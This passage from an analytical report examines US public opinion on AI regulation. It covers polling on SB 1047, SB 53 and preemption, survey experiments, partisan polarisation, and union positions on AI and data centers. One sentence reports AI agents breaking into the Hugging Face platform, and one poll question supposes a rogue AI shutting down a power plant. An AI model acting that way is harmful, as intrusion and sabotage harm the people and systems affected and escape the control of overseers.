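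Sponsors also used polls in disputes over amendments. In early August, after Anthropic had proposed changes to the bill, the AI Policy Institute's *Poll* found that 69 percent of Californians wanted safety standards enforced before any harm occurred, while 17 percent preferred Anthropic's proposal to hold companies liable only after a catastrophe. Respondents also opposed letting companies redact their published safety protocols, by 51 to 25 percent. Hardly any of them can have had an opinion about redactions before the interview, so the redaction result measures a first reaction to a sentence or two.

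### Panels, voter screens and margins of error

The polls also differed in whom they reached. David Binder Research started from the state's list of registered voters and contacted people by phone, email and text message in English and Spanish. The other polls on SB 1047 interviewed people online, mostly through opt-in web panels. Pollsters weight the answers so that underrepresented groups count for more and overrepresented groups count for less. In YouGov's national poll, the weights ranged from 0.35 to 3.5, so one person's answer could count ten times as much as another's.

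Weighting can correct for a shortage of young people or Republicans, but not for differences between people who join panels and people of the same age and party who don't. Those differences could matter in a survey about AI, because panel members are comfortable answering questions on a screen. YouGov warned that its 3.1-point margin of error did not reflect this kind of bias.

A likely-voter screen removes people who probably won't vote. Politicians care most about those who will, but pollsters identify them in different ways, so each method produces a slightly different electorate. David Binder Research combined past voting records with screening questions. Rosenblatt's memo describes its respondents as likely voters but doesn't explain how Bold Decision chose them. Such differences could move a result by several points, and the margins of error in the California polls were about three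 to five points, but both are far too small to explain a 49-point gap in support.

### State polls after SB 1047

SB 53 does not seem to have set off a comparable contest between pollsters. The main advocacy poll in California in 2025 asked about AI more generally. TechEquity, a group that campaigns on technology and economic fairness, commissioned the survey of 1,400 Californians, which ran from 29 April to 8 May. Diffusion's *California AI Compass* (2025) describes a core sample of 1,000 people, plus extra interviews with Black, Asian American and Pacific Islander, and "tech-savvy" adults. Such extra interviews let researchers analyse small groups separately.

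In a survey that the MacArthur Foundation helped pay for, 70 percent of respondents wanted strong laws to make AI fair, and 59 percent worried that AI would benefit only wealthy corporations, according to the foundation's *People in California Want Strong Laws Governing AI*. Few people would object to fairness, so the first figure is little evidence of support for rules on frontier models. TechEquity used the survey in its *California AI Compass* (2025) to criticise the state's privacy agency for arguing that voters did not want restrictions on AI systems.

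AI companies also commission polls, sometimes in support of regulation. Anthropic sponsored a Massachusetts survey in July 2026, days before legislators were due to debate an economic development bill that would require major developers to create safety frameworks. GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) reports that 75 percent of voters supported the AI proposal. Anthropic has long favoured stronger oversight than many of its competitors have, so the result, like that of the Chamber's poll, suited the sponsor.

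### One national standard or fifty state laws

Polls on preemption appear to contradict each other even more sharply. For TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025), the polling firm Morning Consult asked 2,065 registered voters in June 2025 to choose between "a single national development policy" for AI and "50 individual states mandating their own development policies". They chose the national policy by 71 to 29 percent. Two weeks later, the Institute for Family Studies, a research group that opposes preemption, asked 763 people who voted in 2024 about federal legislation that would "block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". In *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025), 55 percent opposed the legislation, 18 percent supported it and 27 percent were unsure.

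A voter could sensibly give both answers. TechNet asked who should ideally make the rules, and made the alternative sound chaotic. The institute asked about taking power away from the states, without saying what would replace their laws. TechNet's main question had no "don't know" option, although about a fifth of its respondents chose that answer on several other questions. It also offered no way to choose both levels of government. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) tested that possibility, and 73 percent of voters wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI.

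Arguments had less effect in the TechNet poll than the choice of options. After the first question, respondents went through a series of statements, nearly all favourable to a national standard, about Chinese competition, struggling start-ups and the thousand AI bills before state legislatures. When Morning Consult then repeated the question, support for a national policy had risen from 71 to 76 percent. In TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), from November, it rose from 71 to 75 percent.

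Opponents of preemption also got their highest figures from loaded questions. In the Common Sense Media poll, 59 percent opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Opposition was 70 percent when the poll mentioned that blocking the states could weaken protections for children, and 81 percent agreed with a statement that AI brings risks and "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines". The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin* (September 2025) used a more loaded question, which asked whether Congress should give priority to stopping state AI laws or to protecting children from "addiction, sexual exploitation, and suicide". Ninety percent chose protecting children. Congress could do both or neither, so the result mostly measures concern for children rather than opinion on preemption.

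The plainer questions produced more consistent answers. In November 2025, when House leaders were considering adding preemption to a defence bill, the Institute for Family Studies' *Poll* found 57 percent opposed and 19 percent in favour. The result in June had been almost the same, so mentioning a military spending bill evidently made little difference. For a larger survey of almost 6,200 people, reported in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) tried to word every question neutrally, and they acknowledged that their institute had campaigned against preemption. Sixty-two percent said that states should be free to regulate the use of AI in businesses and homes. Across the sponsors who opposed preemption, support for their side ranged from 55 to 62 percent on simple questions and from 70 to 90 percent on loaded ones.

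People's views on federal leadership also depend on whether Congress acts. Rosenblatt found that Californians preferred federal to state policy on AI safety by 51 to 25 percent. A month later, the AI Policy Institute and Ball asked what should happen if Congress did not act. In that case, 47 percent wanted California to take the lead, while 34 percent still wanted only the federal government to regulate AI. Like Rosenblatt, the independent polls by Annenberg and Fox News found more support for federal leadership than for state leadership. Most voters seem to want national rules, but not a ban on state laws in the meantime.

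### What sponsors publish

A sponsor can also influence the debate by choosing which results to release, and when. Shortly before the final votes on SB 1047, *Politico*'s California newsletter reported the Chamber's poll, in which a plurality opposed the bill. The question was still unpublished, so readers could not see what Bold Decision had told respondents about the bill. The Chamber added the full results later that day, according to The American Prospect.

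Groups that pay for polls tend to headline the most favourable number. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) led with the question that had no "not sure" option. TechNet's *New Poll* (2025) led with the 75 percent from the end of the survey rather than the 71 percent from the beginning. It also reported that 68 percent did not want state and local authorities to set "security standards" for AI, but the question had asked about "national security standards", which are much easier to leave to the federal government. TechNet's chief executive, Moore (2025), cited the June figure of 76 percent during the debate over pausing state AI laws, although the question had not mentioned a pause.

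Opponents of preemption overstated their results too. The Institute for Family Studies wrote that majorities "across parties" rejected preemption, but its own figures showed 43 percent of Trump voters opposed, 25 percent in favour and 32 percent unsure. In May 2026, the Tech Oversight Project's *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026) reported that voters in the California district of Republican congressman Jay Obernolte opposed his efforts to weaken the state's AI protections. Obernolte was promoting a preemption bill, so a group that wanted to pressure him had good reason to poll his constituents. The poll surveyed 866 likely voters (Tech Oversight Project, 2026), which is a respectable sample for one district but can't represent the country.

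People who compile polls also choose which ones to include. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) lists dozens of surveys, including preemption polls by Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies, but neither of TechNet's. Sponsors may also commission polls and never publish them. Outsiders can't count the unpublished polls, so averaging the published ones would not remove the resulting bias.

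### Results that hold across sponsors

Voters preferred mandatory safety checks to voluntary ones in polls by two different groups. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* found that 65 percent preferred required government review of the most capable models before release, while 22 percent preferred voluntary review. A month earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI safeguards, asked Republican voters about independent security testing. Seventy-one percent wanted it to be mandatory, 17 percent wanted it voluntary and 12 percent wanted models released without it, according to The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026).

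Both sponsors wanted that answer, but researchers with no stake in it got a similar one. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland shows its respondents briefings and arguments reviewed by experts on each side of the debate. It found that 78 percent favoured letting the government audit AI programs already in use and make companies fix any problems, almost the same as in 2024. Support among Republicans was 82 percent. The Chamber's poll doesn't contradict these results, because its respondents never learned that SB 1047 required any safety checks.

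Few voters want no regulation at all. In early 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) covered ten closely contested House districts and eight states with competitive Senate races. In both surveys 81 percent favoured guardrails, and 8 percent in the districts and 6 percent in the states favoured no regulation. The House survey had 2,830 respondents, or fewer than 300 per district on average, so it provides little information about any single race. "Guardrails" is also an appealing word that can describe rules of any strength. The institute's June survey offered clearer choices. Respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78 to 8 percent, and to a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66 to 21 percent.

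Voters also support penalties for the most serious harms, but less so for minor ones. When Toscano and Stone asked when AI companies should face major fines, 70 percent said yes if a system gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69 percent if one went rogue and shut down a power plant. Only 43 percent said yes if a system gave a student incorrect study help. The Institute for Family Studies is mainly concerned with children and families, yet its respondents supported liability for catastrophes about as strongly as respondents to a July 2024 AI Policy Institute poll, where 70 percent supported SB 1047's liability for catastrophic harm.

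General feelings about AI are less stable than support for safeguards. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a March 2026 presentation by Blue Rose Research, includes two questions about optimism, neither of which contained an argument. The firm tests political messages for their effect on support for Democrats. When asked about AI's long-term impact on society, 18 percent of respondents were optimistic and 39 percent were pessimistic. When asked about the future development of AI, 44 percent were optimistic and 41 percent were pessimistic.

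Blue Rose also ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other over the previous year. The AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, had found a similar lack of urgency in California. In July 2024, 47 percent said that a legislator's support for SB 1047 would make no difference to their vote, while 38 percent said it would make them more likely to vote for that legislator and 16 percent said less likely. People in the Blue Rose surveys worried most about work, with 79 percent concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses caused by AI.

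## Survey experiments on what people prefer and what changes their minds

A plain poll can show that people changed their answers, but it rarely shows why. In the 2024 joint poll on SB 1047, for instance, every respondent read the same arguments, so nobody can tell how people would have answered without them. A survey experiment provides that comparison by randomly assigning respondents to read different things, or nothing. In a large sample, random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, party and worry about AI, and in traits that nobody measured. If the groups' answers then differ by more than chance would produce, what they read caused the difference.

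### How a conjoint experiment works

People who support a whole bill may like only some of its parts. A conjoint experiment measures support for each part by varying the parts at random. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report one they ran in December 2025 in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their proposals for regulating AI varied in whether the purpose was to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally.

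A respondent might see two proposals on AI in policing. In the first, government authorities would write national rules to protect people's safety. In the second, technology firms would write international rules to promote innovation. If the respondent picks the first, researchers can't tell whether safety, government or national control was the attraction. But the next pair mixes the features differently, and so do the pairs that other respondents see. Over thousands of pairs, safety proposals come with government rules as often as with company rules, and with national rules as often as with international ones. Researchers can therefore measure the effect of a proposal's purpose by subtracting the share of innovation proposals that people chose from the share of safety proposals that they chose. The same subtraction works for every other feature.

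Each respondent judged nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, after reading about the benefits and risks of AI in that area. The 2,012 Americans therefore judged 36,216 proposals. The purpose of the rules mattered far more to them than who would write the rules or how far they would reach:

| Feature | Share of proposals that Americans chose | US difference in points | Difference in all seven countries |
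|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Safety 58%, innovation 42% | 16.8 | 12.5 |
| Who develops the rules | Government 51%, technology firms 49% | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Level | International 50%, national 50% | 0.4 (not significant) | 2.9 |

In about 43 percent of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so respondents could not choose between safety and another purpose. Where the purposes differed, the US estimate implies that Americans chose safety about 65 percent of the time. The effect of safety was larger in the United Kingdom (22.2 points) and Germany (21 points), and smallest in China (1.3 points).

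Many people who chose safety evidently did not mind the alternative. Respondents also rated each proposal from 1 to 7, and across the seven countries a safety purpose raised the rating by only 0.22 points. Even the less popular version of each feature scored above the midpoint. Forced choices reveal mild preferences as well as strong ones. Safety was also easy to choose because the survey did not describe what respondents might lose from less innovation.

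The weak preference for government rules is more surprising. When the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked voters directly in June 2026 whether government or companies should lead on safety standards, they preferred government by 62 to 24 percent, according to its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). The wording and sponsor differ from those of the conjoint experiment, but people answering the direct question also had only to consider who should be in charge. Conjoint respondents could consider the purpose first, and many seem to have decided on that alone. Some may have formed their view of government during the survey. Across the seven countries, the preference for government rules was three to four points stronger in the second and third subject areas that people saw than in the first, which implies that they had hardly any preference when they began.

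Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the current US approach, which they describe as national, company-led and focused on innovation, resembles the combination that respondents liked least. For Americans, the mismatch is mostly about the purpose of the rules, since they had only a slight preference about who writes them and none about the level at which they are made. The experiment didn't cover frontier models, state laws, audits or penalties, so it can't show whether people would prefer SB 1047 to SB 53.

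An exploratory comparison in the same experiment may help explain why laws differ from public opinion. Among respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, the preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker than among those with none of these advantages, and the preference for government rules was 8.6 points stronger. Legislators and lobbyists usually come from the more privileged group. But the comparison combines all seven countries, so the gaps in the United States could be larger or smaller.

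Inattention doesn't seem to explain the results. The survey company Dynata recruited respondents from online panels, and 43.5 percent of the Americans failed a demanding attention check. When Lundgren and Tallberg dropped the people who failed, the preferences became slightly stronger. Respondents in all countries also picked the first proposal 56 percent of the time, but random placement cancels out the effect of order.

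### Warnings of catastrophe

Supporters of frontier AI laws often warn of disasters that have not happened. Critics object that these warnings distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this objection in three experiments with 10,800 people, all American except 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none.

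The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February 2024 and 0.25 points in June. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The only sign of a reduction came in May, when people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing many hypotheses. The larger June experiment found a small, insignificant difference in the opposite direction. Even after reading about existential risk, people considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophes.

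These experiments measured what individuals worry about, but a legislature can consider only a limited number of AI bills in a session. Catastrophic risks could therefore crowd out other problems in the legislature even if voters care about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, accepts the evidence about individuals but leaves open whether narratives about catastrophe redirect funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

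Greater worry about AI also does not necessarily lead to greater support for a law. Hoes and Gilardi asked about AI governance in their May experiment, but the main text of their article reports only the effects on beliefs about risks and benefits. They measured those beliefs in the same survey that showed people the headlines, so the experiment does not show whether the effects lasted even a day. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have directly tested whether warnings of catastrophe raise support for a frontier AI law.

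Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend emphasising nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. Some of the researchers work for advocacy groups, so they were looking for messages useful in a campaign.

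Describing a real incident may make warnings of AI catastrophe more believable. For *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), the consultancy Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups. The first round's script mentioned Elon Musk, OpenAI head Sam Altman and Anthropic head Dario Amodei, and participants dismissed its warnings as conjecture. For the second round, Engagious replaced those references with an account of how, that summer, AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Participants in that round took the future dangers seriously, and many were horrified.

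Engagious did not assign people to the scripts at random, and focus groups are small, so the change between rounds is only suggestive. But most participants had not previously heard of the Hugging Face incident. If the wider public was equally unaware, that would help explain why Quinnipiac's figures on expected harm from AI hardly changed after the summer.

### Arguments about jobs and China

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, including 3,979 Americans, conducted in October and early November 2024. Some participants read one of three statements about automation and AI by a fictitious politician, while a control group read nothing. The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The optimistic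 one predicted new jobs and higher productivity, and promised to keep the country at the cutting edge. The third combined the two.

In the control group, 64 percent said that politicians should intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 points and the balanced statement by 4 points, while the optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6 points. The effects did not differ significantly between the three countries.

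"Intervene" can mean subsidizing AI as well as restricting it. When Battiston and colleagues asked about particular policies, all three statements, including the optimistic one, raised support for regulating or breaking up large technology companies by similar, small amounts. Pessimism about jobs therefore made people want politicians to intervene, but it did not make them more likely than readers of the other statements to choose regulation.

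The effect had also faded when Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, and they found no remaining difference between the groups. A sample of that size would probably have revealed a lasting effect of 6.7 points, but it could easily have missed an effect half that size. Donald Trump had won the presidential election in the meantime, and the German government had fallen. News of these events may have weakened the effect of the few paragraphs participants had read about AI.

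Real campaigns could have larger or smaller effects than this experiment found. Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, which requires more attention than most political advertisements get. But a campaign can repeat its message for months, and its opponents can reply just as often. The balanced statement, in which one politician mentions both benefits and dangers, raised demand for intervention by less than the pessimistic one did. It is the closest the experiment came to presenting both sides, but it only loosely resembles an organised counter-campaign.

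Battiston and colleagues also asked whether people would sign a petition on Change.org. About 43 percent said they would, but only around 3 percent did. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced the share willing to sign by 3 and 3.5 percentage points. The pessimistic statement, which warned about jobs, had no significant effect on willingness and did not produce more signatures. The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is therefore too broad.

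People may react differently when AI threatens their own work. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and colleagues in which workers watched videos of language models performing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for traditional redistribution. The statements that Battiston and colleagues used in their own study did not make participants significantly more worried about their own jobs, so the participants were probably thinking of workers in general. Heinrich and Witko argue in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2025) that self-interest and concern for society probably both shape these attitudes.

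Opponents of SB 1047 made the opposite argument about jobs, that regulation would drive employers out of California. Battiston's optimistic statement is the closest available test of that argument, but it was about AI creating jobs and didn't mention a law destroying them. Its 2.6-point effect is therefore weak evidence of how well the opponents' message works.

No randomised experiment in 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested the argument that regulation would help China win an AI race. Many voters would be receptive to that argument, since RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that most Americans consider US leadership in AI crucial. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April 2026 survey in which most voters, when forced to choose, preferred stricter rules even at the risk of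 ceding the lead to China.

The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a similar pattern. Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation, but majorities in both parties then favoured five proposals before Congress for regulating AI. Support might have been higher without that argument, but the survey had no comparison group that had not read it.

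GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a survey experiment from before ChatGPT, tested messages about the U.S.-China race itself. It concludes that explaining the dangers of an arms race also requires explaining the policy trade-offs. Opinions of AI and China may have changed since the experiment.

### Could AI regulation become polarised?

In a party-cue experiment, some respondents learn that a party or its leader supports a policy, while others read only about the policy. If Democrats and Republicans disagree more in the first group, the cue has polarised them. No such experiment on AI rules seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. This is a serious gap because a president's endorsement might change more minds than any argument about the technology.

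Experiments on other issues have given mixed results. *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues* (Skytte, 2025) reports that earlier experiments with artificial texts commonly found that people adopted their leaders' positions. When Skytte used real news coverage, most people barely changed their views. Real articles tend to contain more information about the policy, so readers have something besides party to judge it by. One news story about Trump's position on an AI bill might therefore move few Republicans. But many people know little about AI regulation, so they may rely on party more than they would on a familiar issue.

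Political statements can bring people's views closer together when they don't come from a familiar leader. Battiston and colleagues found that a pessimistic statement from a fictitious politician raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had started out optimistic, while an optimistic one reduced demand for intervention only among pessimists. They suggest that parties avoid the subject partly because it doesn't divide voters usefully. But respondents had no reason to like or dislike a fictitious politician, and the same words from Trump or a leading Democrat could have pushed them apart.

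Ideology made little difference to people's preferences in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment. They measured ideology with questions about income equality, public ownership and government's responsibility to provide for people, and did not ask Americans which party they supported. Someone can hold conservative views on all three without yet knowing what Republican leaders think about AI.

Beliefs about AI's economic effects are already more partisan. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada by Sophie Borwein and colleagues. People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies to delay or stop job losses, while optimists preferred help for workers to adapt, such as retraining. These beliefs tended to follow party lines, and the researchers think politicians could easily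 exploit the division. Because the survey was not an experiment, it can't show whether voters took their beliefs from their parties or formed them independently.

State legislators were less divided in the early years of AI policy. *How new issues become polarized* (2026) combines a survey of legislators with case studies and finds broad bipartisan support even for some of the more controversial regulations. Because AI was a new issue, the parties had no established positions and interest groups had not yet formed stable coalitions. The paper identifies four things that could end this agreement: rival definitions of the problem, disputes over policy tools, which groups take part, and which institutions handle the issue.

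Trust in AI companies has split along party lines. In 2024, 60 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By 2026, the figures were 53 percent of Republicans and 65 percent of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center (2026). The national figure was 59 percent in both years, so the split does not show in the overall trend.

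President Trump's enthusiasm for AI may be one cause. Axios (2026) reports that 44 percent of Republicans and 35 percent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, and suggests that Trump may be reassuring some Republicans. It also offers another explanation: younger voters lean Democratic and fear that AI will take entry-level jobs. Only an experiment could separate the president's influence from that fear. Even if Republicans come to like AI more, they may continue to support safety tests, as many people who are optimistic about AI already do.

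*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, an experiment registered to run from 21 August to 1 November 2026, randomly assigns participants to think about their economic identity or a different one. Participants then divide $100 among four organisations that address different economic and social problems. This design can show whether people's priorities for AI depend on which identity they have in mind, but it does not vary what party leaders support.

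## Unions, advocacy groups and religious bodies: what they ask for and whom they join

Unions are the largest organisations asking for AI rules in the United States, and most of the rules they want would restrict employers rather than the companies that build frontier models. AI safety groups have far fewer members and mainly seek duties for a handful of developers. Child-safety, civil-rights, conservative and religious groups have other aims. Many of these groups still support one another's causes, partly because they share opponents.

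An organisation's programmes and letters show what its leaders will say in public. They are weaker evidence of what its members think or how much money and time it will spend on each demand.

### What unions ask for

The AFL-CIO, a federation of 65 unions with nearly 15 million members, published eight principles on AI in October 2025. The federation's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists bargaining rights first. It calls for employers to negotiate over a new technology before adopting it, and for workers whose jobs disappear to get notice, income support and retraining. It then calls for limits on AI at work. Employers would have to tell workers what data they collect and get their consent, a person would have to review automated decisions, and workers could appeal decisions about scheduling, discipline, pay, hiring and firing. The other principles cover copyright, training, a role for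 workers in publicly funded research, transparency, government purchasing, and civil rights and elections.

Parts of this list resemble a frontier AI bill. The AFL-CIO wants testing before and during use, whistleblower protections, and legal liability with large penalties. But the list sets no threshold for large models and does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. *We Want Good Jobs Today and Tomorrow* (2026), a resolution from the AFL-CIO's June convention, repeats the eight principles and calls for "worker-centered legislation in every state", but it does not mention those dangers either.

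Unions concentrate on the workplace partly because their members already deal with AI there. SEIU (2023), which represents more than two million people in health care, public services and other service jobs, told senators that electronic monitoring and automated management were "already pervasive". The AFL-CIO describes systems that punish workers for not smiling enough or for taking a bathroom break. It also warns of systems that alert managers when someone says "union", so surveillance threatens unions as well as their members.

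Unions also already have the power to bargain. They can restrict scheduling software through a contract without waiting for a legislature, and renegotiate the contract when the software changes. But a union's contract with a hospital cannot control how OpenAI trains a model. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, a brief written with the AFL-CIO's technology institute, argues that workers need "countervailing power" as employers deploy AI. The Communications Workers of America (CWA) likewise tells its members to bargain over surveillance, automated discipline and the pace of work.

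Each union also raises concerns specific to its trade. The Teamsters, who are outside the AFL-CIO and have more than 1.3 million members, worry most about driverless vehicles. When the Senate was considering a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in June 2025, the union objected that states would lose oversight of "driverless trucks, AI surveillance, or job-killing automation", according to the Dallas Express. Its president, Sean O'Brien, called the ban "a disaster for communities and working people" in a letter that Godoy reported for Reuters. O'Brien had spoken at the 2024 Republican convention, so Republican senators could not easily dismiss the letter as a Democratic complaint. By May 2026, Teamsters and AFL-CIO groups had blocked bills favourable to driverless vehicles in at least eight states that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (2026).

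Screen actors want control over digital replicas of themselves. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, celebrated a 2024 California law that restricts contracts allowing a studio to use a replica in place of a performer's work. Such a clause is valid only if it gives a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and a lawyer or union represented the performer. SAG-AFTRA later sponsored a bill to make developers disclose the copyrighted material they use to train generative models.

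National Nurses United accuses hospitals of using AI to push unsafe staffing levels, replace nurses' clinical judgement and monitor staff. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) has the longest list of demands. In *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a resolution adopted in July 2026, it calls for a right to refuse untested systems, no student-facing AI in elementary schools, a ban on companion chatbots for children until at least age 16, and a "tech tax" on AI profits. It also opposes the unrestricted use of AI in warfare. In the same resolution, the union demands research free of industry funding and promotes its National Academy for AI Instruction, a training programme with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

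The California Federation of Labor Unions, which represents 2.3 million members, has turned more of this programme into law than any national union. In February 2026 its president, Lorena Gonzalez, appeared near the state capitol with AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler and the heads of four state federations, including Iowa's. Lassen News' *Union leaders have a message for Newsom* reports that they wanted limits on managers' use of predictive AI, advance notice of AI-related job cuts and curbs on workplace surveillance. Iowa has traditionally voted early in presidential primaries, and Governor Gavin Newsom was a likely candidate for 2028.

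The federation's main bill, SB 947, stops employers from relying entirely on AI to fire or discipline workers. The Assembly passed it 53 to 14 and the Senate 28 to 10, according to the California State Senate. Newsom signed it with other workplace AI bills on 30 September 2026. In *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, Johnson (2026) describes limits on how employers can use AI to fire, override or monitor workers. None of those limits depends on how much computing power a developer used to train the model.

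### Why some unions support catastrophic-risk bills

The leaders of SAG-AFTRA, the screen actors' union, urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, though actors have no special knowledge of dangers such as biological weapons. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom* (2024) describes letters from SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and Fund Her, all warning of catastrophic harm from unregulated AI. SAG-AFTRA's leaders also signed a letter from Hollywood figures, quoted by Government Technology, complaining that "billionaire opponents" dismissed such dangers as fantastical. The signatories evidently took the danger seriously, but they were also opposing an industry that many of them were already fighting over digital replicas.

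Gonzalez combined the two motives in the AFL-CIO's announcement of its principles, saying that "unregulated AI poses an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity." In AI safety circles, an existential threat usually means human extinction or something close to it. Gonzalez was promoting a workplace agenda, so she may have meant the survival of jobs as much as of people.

Frontier AI bills also contain provisions that unions would want anyway. Whistleblower protection, for example, is employment law, even if it covers only a small number of well-paid engineers. Most union members also lose nothing under these bills, which bind a few developers and do not stop anyone from building a data center or driving a truck.

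Perhaps the strongest common interest is keeping states free to regulate. The moratorium that O'Brien opposed on behalf of truck drivers would have threatened California's frontier AI rules too. A union with no view on catastrophic risk therefore had good reason to join AI safety groups in opposing preemption.

### The fight over data centers

Unions disagree most sharply over data centers. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt data center construction until the federal government sets safeguards for AI. Construction unions saw the bill as a threat to one of their few growing sources of work. Excluding data centers, private nonresidential construction spending fell by nearly 8 percent in the year to June 2026, according to *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). In Northern Virginia,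 data center work let one electricians' local take on hundreds of new apprentices.

The building trades have also made agreements with AI companies. North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), a coalition of 14 unions, announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March and a labour agreement for an Oracle and OpenAI campus in Michigan in April. In return, the companies get allies who can speak at city council meetings as local workers. Fortune (2026) reports that unions answer complaints about water, electricity bills and noise more bluntly than technology executives do, and that they often side with pro-business Republicans. Democrats then have to choose between construction unions and progressives.

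The positions that unions took in mid-2026 ranged from support for a moratorium to active lobbying against one:

| Organisation | Position on a data center moratorium |
|---|---|
| National Nurses United | Endorses the Sanders bill |
| American Association of University Professors | Endorses the Sanders bill |
| Association of Flight Attendants | Its president wants a slowdown, but the union has not formally endorsed the bill |
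| AFSCME (state and local government workers) | Delegates proposed considering state and local moratoriums |
| AFT | Does not support one and defers to the AFL-CIO |
| AFL-CIO | Wants data centers built with union labour instead |
| International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers | Asked its members to lobby Congress against one |

Most of these positions come from Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026). Arria's *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (2026) counts the flight attendants among the bill's backers, but Bloomberg Law's account is probably more reliable because it is more precise and includes an interview with their president, Sara Nelson. About half a dozen union leaders appeared with Sanders, the bill's author, at an event in April, but only Nelson and the nurses' representative explicitly supported a slowdown, so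 appearing with him seems to be poor evidence of support for the bill.

The AFL-CIO's compromise resolution demanded that data centers use union labour and pay their fair share of energy and water costs. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reports that the unions passed it easily, although Nelson said it fell short. The proposal in AFSCME's *Data Centers* (2026), which came from locals in Pennsylvania and Oregon, also opposed state and local subsidies.

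Some governors have tried to satisfy both sides with labour standards. Pennsylvania's Josh Shapiro wrote proposals with union leaders that would make data centre developers pay prevailing wages and create at least 200 construction jobs, according to E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*. These standards may satisfy electricians, but they offer little to neighbours worried about electricity rates and water, concerns that Brookings found among hundreds of local opposition groups in rural, urban and suburban areas.

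Other unionists reject the industry altogether. In March 2026, MLK Labor (2026), the union council for the Seattle area, resolved that the AI industry "seeks to enslave the human soul". After an electricians' union official defended data centers in August, the president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union replied in September. He argued that unions should unite against data centers because of the technology they make possible.

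The split matters less for SB 53 than it may seem, because construction unions objected to a ban on building data centers, and their statements don't oppose safety tests or incident reports. But the split makes it harder for unions to lead the most popular campaign against AI. Mills Rodrigo cites a Gallup finding that seven in ten Americans oppose a data center in their area, and argues that unions cannot use that opposition while their most powerful members are building the centers.

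### AI safety groups and their donors

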